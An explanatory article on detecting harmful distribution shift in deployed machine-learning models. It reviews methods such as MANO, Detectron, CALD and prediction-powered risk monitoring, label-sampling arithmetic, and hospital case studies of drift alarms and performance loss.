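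Part of the problem is how networks calculate probabilities. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) argue in *MANO* that the exponential magnifies errors in the raw scores. For example, with two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 88%. If a shift wrongly raises the 2 to a 5, the probability becomes 99.3%.

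They replace the exponential with 1 + q + q²/2, where q is the raw score. The same error then moves the probability from 83% to 95%, which leaves more room for doubt. Across 12 benchmarks, the score they calculate from these probabilities tracked accuracy better than 11 earlier methods. The score rises with accuracy but doesn't estimate it directly, so converting it into a percentage requires labelled results from other shifts. The method also returns to the ordinary softmax when the model's outputs on the new data are confident on average, even if most of them are wrong.

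Confidence also leaves out most of what the network has calculated about an image. ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 numbers before it chooses a class. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that when these numbers change slightly, only one direction of change out of 768 affects the top probability. An image can therefore look unlike anything in its predicted class without any loss of confidence.

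Shin and Kim combine the model's confidence with the distance between the new image and correctly classified training images of the predicted class. They measure the distance only in directions that vary little in the training data, because confidence already reflects most of the information in the other directions. In 382 of 385 combinations of model and shift, the combined score ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone. The gains were largest on natural shifts but often small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC for two versions of ViT-B/16. The score can help an operator choose which predictions to have a person review, but it doesn't estimate overall accuracy.

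### Training a model to contradict itself

Disagreement methods test how strongly the training data constrain a model's predictions on new data. If a new patient resembles hundreds of patients in the training data, a model can hardly change its prediction for that patient without getting many of the others wrong. But if no patient in the training data is similar, two models can agree on all the training patients and still give opposite predictions for the new one.

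Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron:

1. Train a new model of the same type to predict the known labels correctly and to contradict the deployed model on the new items.
2. Train further models to contradict it on the items where the earlier ones failed to.
3. Record the share of new items on which at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed one.
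4. Repeat the procedure with unseen reference items in place of the new ones, and compare the two shares.

Suppose the retrained models disagree with the deployed model on 14 of 20 new items but only 5 of 20 reference items. The higher rate of disagreement suggests that the new items lie outside the region where the model's training makes its predictions reliable.

The training has to put agreement on known data first, so Ginsberg and colleagues give each of m new items a weight of 1/(m + 1). With ten new items, contradicting the deployed model on all of them counts for 10/11, which is less than getting one more known item right. For problems with more than two classes, the training also spreads the probability evenly over the classes that the deployed model did not choose.

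The test outperformed earlier detectors on image and tabular data, particularly with few samples, and can work with as few as ten new items. Its main drawback is that the operator has to retrain models for each comparison. An alarm shows that other models, equally good on the known data, would give different answers on the new items. The deployed model's answers may still be right, so an alarm doesn't establish that accuracy has fallen.

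### CALD and tabular foundation models

Retraining is impractical for tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on millions of synthetic tables. A user supplies a labelled table and some new rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without any further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapted the disagreement idea to two of these models, TabPFN and TabICL. (PFN stands for prior-fitted network, the technical name for this type of model.)

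CALD briefly adjusts only the decoder, the final part of the network, to predict correctly on an "anchor" set of labelled reference rows while contradicting the model's original predictions on a new batch. These aims conflict if the new rows resemble the anchor rows, so the loss on the anchor set stays high. If the rows differ, the decoder can do both and the anchor loss falls, so CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

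To find out what is unusual, the operator first runs the procedure on K batches of normal data. CALD raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the lowest share α of those K results. If nothing has changed, the probability of an alarm is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

With α = 5% and the 50 batches used in the study, the bound is about 7%. It doesn't apply to the study's main results, because Nguyen and colleagues chose a learning rate for each dataset partly using data they knew to be shifted. They report that a learning rate fixed in advance gave similar detection on average, with false alarm rates close to the bound.

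They tested CALD on 14 datasets against 15 other detectors, using batches of 128 rows. Half of the datasets were tables, and the other half were images or text that another network had converted to numbers. They classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. Averaging the published results over each group of seven gives this comparison:

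| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model's top probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on the network's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

MMD detected nearly every harmful shift but also raised alarms on most of the benign ones, which is expected of a test for any change in the inputs. Of the methods in this table, CALD with TabICL best balanced detecting harmful shifts with staying silent on benign ones. Its lead over monitoring the top probability is less certain, because it comes entirely from Adult Income, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. CALD never raised an alarm on that dataset, while monitoring the top probability always did. Without Adult Income, CALD would have stayed silent on benign shifts 50% of the time and top-probability monitoring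 52%.

Some of CALD's false alarms are also debatable. On Bank Marketing, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and CALD almost always raised an alarm. These alarms count as errors in the study, but an operator who could tolerate a drop of only 3 points would want them.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that the anchor loss is lower on average when the shift is severe enough. None of the ten benchmarks they checked met the theorem's condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee detection on these datasets. But when they measured the conflict between the two aims directly, it was stronger on normal data than on shifted data in nine of the ten, so the explanation behind the theorem is probably right.

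A method that uses the anchor loss can't separate harmful from benign shifts perfectly. Accuracy changes only when a shift makes the inputs the model gets wrong more or less common, but the anchor loss responds to changes in any inputs. A large shift from one group of easy cases to another can therefore trigger an alarm without changing accuracy. The method doesn't cover label shift or concept shift.

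Using Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a model built to withstand drift, did not make any of the harmful shifts harmless. The model is pretrained on synthetic tables whose underlying rules change over time. On the 14 datasets, its average change in accuracy on the shifted data was −1.4 points. The three datasets on which it did measurably worse were all made from images, so the result is weaker evidence about the gradual changes in tables that it was designed to handle.

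### Tracking errors as labels arrive

When labels arrive late, an operator can measure harm directly by tracking the model's errors. In their 2022 paper, Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm only when the evidence shows that the average loss has increased by more than a chosen tolerance:

lower bound on production loss > upper bound on reference loss + tolerance

Suppose a model's error rate is 10% on 1,000 labelled reference cases, and the upper bound on its true rate is 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the operator raises an alarm once the lower bound on the production error rate passes 17.5%. If the true rate in production is 25%, an ordinary bound that the operator checks only once would typically pass 17.5% after about 130 labels. The bound used here needs somewhat more labels because, like the sequential tests in the previous section, it stays valid however often the operator checks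 it.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, whatever kind of shift occurs. The method doesn't assume that P(Y|X) is unchanged, so it also covers concept shift. It needs a loss with a fixed maximum, such as one that is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a lender's financial losses would need a cap. The labelled cases must also represent the cases the operator cares about, which is a problem if labels exist only for approved loans.

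Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a small network on handwritten digits from MNIST-C, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only one of the three corruptions, moving and distorting the digit, was consistently harmful, although it looked the mildest to a person. They also tested a classifier that returns a set of labels meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the strongest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

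The method tracks average loss since monitoring began, so a long period of low loss can hide a later rise. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 cases and then rises to 25%. The overall average reaches 15% only after another 5,000 cases, so an alarm with a 5-point tolerance can't be expected before then. Starting new tests along the way avoids this delay but weakens the false alarm guarantee, as with the betting tests in the previous section.

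### Predicting errors with a second model

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) extends risk tracking to cases without production labels by training a second model to predict the first model's errors. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. For example, if the first model does badly on one group of customers, the second model only has to recognise that group.

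The second model usually predicted errors poorly. In the tests on tabular data, its predictions explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors. Amoukou and colleagues therefore used the predictions only to separate large errors from small ones. Using labelled reference data, they set one threshold for what counted as a large true error and another for how large a predicted error had to be for a case to be flagged. They chose both thresholds to flag as many of the large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In production, they tracked the share of cases that were flagged.

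Suppose the second model flags 10% of reference cases and a fifth of those flags are false, so 2% of all reference cases are falsely flagged. If it later flags 25% of production cases, the method subtracts the 2% and estimates that at least 23% of production cases have large errors, before allowing for sampling error. The guarantee against false alarms depends on false flags being no more common in production than in the reference data.

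That assumption is stricter than it looks. If a fifth of the flags are still false, false flags now make up 5% of all cases, and correctly flagged large errors make up 20%. The alarm would still be right in this example, because the share of correctly flagged large errors has risen from 8%. A false alarm is more likely if the new data include a group for which the second model wrongly predicts large errors. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic tests. Like any monitor that uses only the inputs, this one also misses concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

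They compared tracking the flagged share with tracking the average predicted error.

| Test | What the monitor tracked | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shifts in four tables | Flagged share | 83% | 11% |
| Simulated shifts in four tables | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Census data, other states and years | Flagged share | 48% | 1.9% |
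| Census data, other states and years | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

In the simulations, a shift counted as harmful if the same method raised an alarm when given the true errors. The 83% therefore measures agreement with a version of the method that has labels, and the two methods were tested on different sets of harmful shifts. In the census test, any increase in error counted as harmful, which partly explains both why the better method missed half the harmful shifts and why the share of false alarms was low. If 90% of the shifts were harmful, a detector that fired at random would still do well on false alarms, because only about 10% of its alarms would be false.

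### Correcting cheap labels with a few true ones

An operator who can afford some labels can combine them with many cheaper ones from another model. In Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, the other model labels a large sample, and a small sample with true labels corrects for its mistakes:

estimated error = error by cheap labels on the large sample + (error by true labels − error by cheap labels) on the small sample

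Suppose a language model grades 1,000 answers from a chatbot and marks 20% as wrong. People also check another 100 answers and find 18 wrong, while the language model marks 14 of the same 100 as wrong. The language model underestimates the error rate on these answers by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20 + 4 = 24%.

The correction also gives a more precise estimate from the same human-checked answers. With the 100 checked answers alone, the 95% margin is about plus or minus 7.5 points. If the people and the language model disagreed on only 6 of those answers, the margin of the combined estimate is about 5.3 points. The more often the two agree, the smaller the margin. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the weight given to the language model's labels, using only earlier data, so that a poor grader has less influence.

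The false alarm guarantee holds however bad the second model is, because the true labels correct its bias. This is a clear advantage over methods that use no labels. The guarantee still requires the checked items to be a random sample of the same production data. If people check only the answers that users complain about, the correction will be wrong for the others.

In the experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled items at each step. The table shows when, on average, each method raised an alarm.

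| Task | Error passes the tolerated level | With cheap and true labels | With true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Questions to a language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The cheap labels shortened the delay by 20% on the images and 12% on the questions. A monitor that used only unlabelled images raised no alarm during the test. A better grader shortened the delay further. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five grading models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. These times depend on a generous false alarm allowance of 25% over the life of the monitor, and a stricter one would make every method slower to raise an alarm.

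### What 200 labels can show

After an alarm, it is often simplest to pay for labels. If the model is right on 170 of 200 randomly chosen production cases, its accuracy is 85%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.049

or about 5 points either way. The true accuracy is probably between 80% and 90%. If the model scored 93% on a large reference sample, this is strong evidence of a real drop.

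The same 200 labels are less useful for detecting smaller changes. If accuracy was 93% before the shift, a test for a fall at the 5% level would detect a drop to 85% about 98% of the time, but a drop to 90% only about half the time. Showing that a shift is harmless can also take more labels. Suppose the tolerance is 3 points, so accuracy must stay above 90%, and the model scores 92% on the sample. With 200 labels, the margin of error is 3.8 points, so the true accuracy could be 89%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 700 labels.

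Labelling more cases from a small group can give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on that group. Suppose group B has grown to 15% of production and the operator wants to know the model's accuracy on it. A random sample of 200 would include about 30 people from B, and an accuracy of 75% among them would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Labelling 100 people from each group reduces that margin to 8.5 points. Weighting each group by its share of production still gives the overall accuracy, with a margin of just under 4 points, about the same as before.

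When the operator doesn't know which group has changed, a domain classifier can help find it. Rabanser and colleagues label the items that this classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then check the deployed model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this method distinguished harmful shifts from benign ones using labels for 0.1% to 1% of the sample, which would be 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images.

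A reasonable plan is to label perhaps 50 of the most unusual items to identify the problem and 200 random ones to measure its size. Labelling only the most unusual items wouldn't measure overall accuracy.

### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to check the data pipeline, which is quick and needs no labels. The operator looks for missing values, changed units, new category codes and software updates around the date of the alarm. If incomes have started to arrive in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the operator should fix the data feed. A model retrained on the faulty values would fail again when someone fixed the feed.

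If the data are sound, the operator next locates the shift. Tests on single features, the PSI contribution of each bin and the domain classifier's ranking can all narrow it down to certain customers, cameras or topics. The operator then labels a random sample, plus extra cases from the part that changed. Where a mistake could injure someone, people should take over the affected cases during this work.

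The response depends on what the labels show.

| Result of the labelled sample | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is within the tolerance, overall and in the affected group | Carry on, and update the reference sample |
| Accuracy is low in one group that the system can recognise | Restrict the model: send that group's cases to people until there are enough labels to retrain |
| Similar inputs now have different correct labels | Retrain on recent labels, since the old ones reflect the old rule |
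| Accuracy is low everywhere | Return to an earlier system or to human decisions, then retrain |
| The margin is too wide to tell | Label more cases before making an expensive change |

Developers should test a retrained model on labelled cases that they kept out of the new training data. Running the old and new models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, on 200 cases, the new model corrects 20 of the old one's mistakes and makes 6 new ones. Accuracy rises by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the improvement is probably real. The operator should also run the new model on the old test set, because the earlier conditions may return.

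## Whether drift alarms came before performance loss in deployed systems

Drift monitoring is supposed to warn an operator before a model's mistakes do much harm. To count as an early warning, an alarm has to come before a measured fall in performance and leave time to act. None of six hospital studies published between 2021 and 2026 clearly shows an alarm that did both.

| System and period | Drift measure | Did it change? | Did performance fall? | Order |
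|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray classifier, Ontario, 2016–2020 | Two-sample test on images and model outputs | Yes, after COVID-19 arrived | No, by average AUROC | Alarm without loss |
| Blood-culture model, Amsterdam, 2021–2022 | Control chart of hospital admissions | Yes | No | Alarm without loss |
| Veterans' risk score, US, 2016–2021 | Yearly change in each input | Yes, mostly during 2020 | Yes, from early 2020 | Loss probably first |
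| Admission model, Western Australia, 2018–2023 | PSI of each input | Yes, in almost every quarter | Bed forecasts worsened, mostly in 2020–2022 | Alarm first, but almost always on |
| Death-risk model, Toronto, 2019–2020 | Two-sample test on model outputs | Yes, in April 2020 | Yes, but without dates | Unknown |
| Sepsis alerts, 24 US hospitals, 2019–2020 | Share of patients with an alert | Yes, it more than doubled | Nobody measured it | Unknown |

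Only the veterans' score and the sepsis model were guiding care. The Amsterdam model ran live but doctors couldn't see its predictions, and researchers tested the other three on past records. None of the studies describes an operator acting on a drift detector's alarm.

### Alarms without a measured loss

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. Their classifier looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The drift detector combined the classifier's outputs with 512 numbers summarising each image, and used MMD to compare 500 images from each of two 30-day periods separated by a 30-day gap. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

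That stable average is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. None of the 14 labels was COVID-19, so the score shows that the classifier still recognised familiar findings, but not how useful it was for patients with the new disease. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too. In their simulated shifts, scores for individual findings changed more than the averages but were also noisier.

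The same study shows how much data an image detector can need. The researchers replaced part of the new sample with X-rays of men. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the new sample. If half the patients are normally men, that raises the share of men from 50% to 70%. Comparing the recorded sex of 500 patients in each sample would almost always detect such a rise. Hospitals should therefore monitor patient records as well as images. Because 500 images were enough to detect COVID-19, it must have changed the images far more than the added X-rays of men did.

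The detector's sensitivity also differed between age groups. It detected the shift when Kore and colleagues added 5% more patients aged 18 to 35, which raised that group from 6% of the sample to about 11%. For patients over 65, they had to add 30%, which raised the group from 62% to about 73%. A detector with one overall threshold may therefore miss changes in one group of patients while catching smaller changes in another.

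An alarm can be useful even when measured performance is stable, because the labelled sample may no longer match the population. Suppose an operator labels 90 people from group A and 10 from group B every month because that was once the normal mix. If the groups become equal in size, accuracy on the labelled sample is still 93%, but accuracy across the population has fallen to 85%. The alarm then gives the operator a reason to change how they choose cases to label.

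Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, ran a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria, and measured its performance as labels arrived. They plotted monthly results on control charts, which mark the range of normal variation. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its range, probably in part because COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing. But the model's AUROC averaged 0.78 and stayed within its range, as did two other performance measures. Doctors did not see the predictions, which made the test cleaner because the model could not influence which patients they treated.

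But the study covered only 3,035 visits in a year, or about 250 a month, of which roughly 34 had a positive culture. A monthly AUROC based on so few positive cases has a standard error of about 0.05. With the usual limits of three standard errors, the AUROC could drop from 0.78 to about 0.63 before the chart showed a problem. The results rule out a collapse in performance, but a moderate loss lasting a month or two could have gone unnoticed.

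Some drift alarms occur without performance loss because of what the detector monitors. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of a chest X-ray network in six ways that left its outputs the same. A detector that compared the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while one that compared the outputs raised none.

### A loss that probably came before the alarm

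The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate a patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than 5 million veterans each December and checked the outcomes the following March. The table shows the results for the 10% of patients with the highest scores.

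| Scores from December | Outcome rate, all veterans | Outcome rate, flagged veterans |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% |

The last column shows the model's precision, the share of its warnings that were right. Precision fell most, by 2.7 points, with the scores from December 2019, which used information recorded before the pandemic reached the United States. Most of the changes in the inputs, such as fewer office visits and more telephone appointments, appeared between December 2019 and December 2020. A monitor that compared inputs each December would probably have raised its main alarm after most of the loss had happened.

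Kolla and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They compare 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, but don't report how the inputs changed between 2018 and 2019, so a smaller early alarm is still possible.

Shifted inputs were probably not the main cause of the drop in precision. If the model had kept its 2018 rates of detection and false alarms, the fall in the outcome rate from 3.9% to 3.1% would by itself have reduced precision to about 15.3%, slightly below the actual 15.7%. Removing the inputs that had shifted and retraining the model did not reduce the drift. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, as its stable AUROC shows, but a smaller share of the people it flagged went into hospital or died.

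The pandemic may explain only part of the one-fifth fall in the outcome rate. Even if hospital admissions had halved from mid-March 2020, they would have fallen by only about a tenth over the 90 days. Something else may have contributed, perhaps a change in care or record-keeping.

Counting the model's warnings would not have revealed the loss of performance, because the score is a percentile and the model always flags the top tenth of patients. The loss still had practical consequences. The Veterans Health Administration tracks how many high-risk patients receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. Among the flagged patients who received it, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69% in two years.

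Whether a study reports a performance loss can depend on the measure it uses. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death after surgery, which occurs in about 1% of patients. During the pandemic, the balance between identifying deaths and avoiding false positives became much worse, but AUROC hardly changed for one type of model. Anyone who measured only AUROC for that type would have judged any drift alarm harmless.

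### An alarm that was almost always on

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital near Perth in 2016 and 2017 to predict from the first nurse's assessment whether a patient would be admitted. They tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. PSI for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25, the usual threshold for action, in 23 of the 24 quarters.

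The model's AUROC averaged 0.875 over those six years, compared with 0.860 on data from the training years, but its forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need got worse. Each forecast was the sum of the patients' predicted chances of admission. The average daily error grew from 0.04 beds to 7.4, or about 12% of daily admissions. An average of 0.04 is possible only if days with too many predicted admissions cancel out days with too few, so errors on individual days were probably larger.

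This might not show up in AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day. If the model overestimated every patient's chance of admission by 3.6 percentage points, it would forecast 7.4 beds too many, but the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same.

The PSI alarm was already on in 2018, before most of the deterioration, which happened between 2020 and 2022. But an operator could not have used it to predict when the forecasts would fail. PSI for the time since a patient's last emergency visit was more informative. It was moderate in 2018 and 2019 and high in most quarters after 2020, roughly when the forecasts got worse, so it helps to explain the loss but gave little clear warning of it.

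Retraining every six months reduced the average bed error to 4.0, and retraining every quarter gave a similar 4.5. When an alarm is always on, retraining on a fixed schedule is more useful than relying on the alarm. Updating the reference sample at each retraining could also make PSI informative again.

### When the timing is unclear

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate a model that predicts death within two weeks. When the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, their detector found no shift. With a moving 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The whole-period comparison had mixed the unusual weeks with more normal ones.

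Their detector also fired when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure (BNP) and one for clotting (D-dimer). Performance fell for some patients, and AUROC dropped by 0.12 for those with lung disease. However, one passage dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018, and the next passage swaps the years, so it's unclear from the article whether the alarms came early. When two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one, the detector did not fire. It compared only the model's predictions, so it would miss a new test that barely changed them.

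Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model after each alarm raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. A gain that large is hard to believe, because it would lift even a model that guessed at random from 0.5 to 0.94, and the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main groups of diagnoses they describe. The figure may be a misprint, and it isn't reliable evidence that responding to alarms works.

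The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counts the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case but does not report its accuracy. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before that case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

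Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer healthy patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14%. The rest of the rise came from extra alerts, which may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses reported too many of them. A simple control chart might have revealed the problem sooner. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which puts a limit of three standard deviations at about 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week and 15.2% in the third, so a chart of the combined data would have crossed the limit one to two weeks before the pause. A single hospital's figures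 vary more, and the chart would have shown that staff workload was growing, but not that the model had become less accurate.

### A false alarm from a unit error

Researchers can test a drift measure on population records without using a model. Lu, Song and colleagues (*Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, *BMC Medical Research Methodology*, 2025) compared US cancer patients from different years by age, sex and type of cancer. The population stability index (PSI) ranged from below 0.01 to 2.96. Chi-square tests were significant for most comparisons, although Cramér's V, a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.09. The researchers concluded that PSI had detected real differences between 2000 and recent years that looked negligible by Cramér's V.

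The large PSI values come from a calculation error. PSI requires shares written as proportions, such as 0.14, but the published working for the PSI of 2.96 uses percentages, such as 13.91, which makes the result 100 times too large. The correct value for the ages of patients in 2000 and 2016 is about 0.030, well below the 0.1 that Lu and colleagues treat as the start of a moderate difference. If they calculated the other values in the same way, none of the comparisons reaches 0.1 after correction.

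The study's own effect sizes confirm the corrected PSI of 0.030. With 242,732 patients in 2000 and 288,340 in 2016, that PSI corresponds to a chi-square statistic of about 3,900 and a Cramér's V of 0.086, which agrees with the reported maximum of 0.09. Both measures therefore show a real but small difference. The comparison of cancer types has a further problem, because the shares for 2000 add up to 174% and PSI needs shares that add up to 100%.

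PSI can also miss an important change in the same records. The number of new cancer cases fell by 10% between 2019 and 2020, from 307,830 to 276,929, but each age group's share changed by less than half a percentage point. PSI depends only on shares, so an operator should also monitor the number of records.

### Why credit data from 2020 are hard to interpret

Credit scoring has used PSI for decades, but the 2020 downturn is a poor test of whether it gives early warning. Lenders learn who defaults only months later, and in 2020 many of them let borrowers postpone payments. Suppose a scorecard predicts that 5% of a group will default within a year. The lender records defaults by 2%, while another 4% have postponed their payments. Without the postponements, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 6%, so the scorecard may have been too pessimistic or slightly too optimistic. A PSI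 alarm from that spring could look false because the defaults came later or government support prevented them.

Lenders can reduce this problem by following the same borrowers until the postponed payments fall due and reporting those who postponed separately.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration and European authorities stress the need to monitor medical AI after release but don't specify how to detect a fall in performance, according to the review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but its rules for these systems don't yet apply. A hospital therefore has to choose its own measures, thresholds and response. Kolla and colleagues want regulators to require regular audits, as they do for drugs already on sale, and to set standards for how much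 drift is acceptable.

Rules can also limit what an operator does after an alarm. Schinkel and colleagues note that ethical approval and certification often require a model to stay fixed during evaluation. Subasri and colleagues add that regulators have not clearly defined which parts of a continually updated system may change after approval. Switching a model off may then be quicker than retraining it, so a hospital should decide in advance who can switch it off.

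### Why nobody can estimate how often alarms come first

Even if the six hospital cases were a random sample, finding no clear early warning among them would be compatible with a true early-warning rate as high as 39%. The sample is far from random, because all six cases include part of the pandemic, a sudden change that everyone already knew about. The pandemic also affected patients, treatment and record-keeping at once, so performance could fall for reasons that no input monitor would reveal. Slower changes may give a monitor more time, but they may also be harder to detect.

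The cases aren't fully independent. The Ontario and Toronto studies share three authors, and hospitals from the same group supplied data to both. Researchers also have more reason to write up a dramatic shift than an uneventful year. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, notes that only a few recent reports describe monitoring in live operation.

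The way operators collect labels can also hide failures. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels, which saves money. But suppose a model loses accuracy in 10 of 60 months and the detector fires in 6 of those 10. An operator who labels cases only after an alarm will record those six losses, miss the other four, and conclude that an alarm came before every loss.

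In a fair test, the operator would choose the detector, its threshold and the largest acceptable fall in performance before monitoring starts, then label a random sample every month whether or not there is an alarm. Each sample would have to be large enough to detect a fall of that size, and the operator would record the date of each alarm and each measured fall. If many hospitals and lenders agreed, before seeing the results, to publish these records, including those from uneventful years, researchers could estimate how often drift alarms give useful warning.
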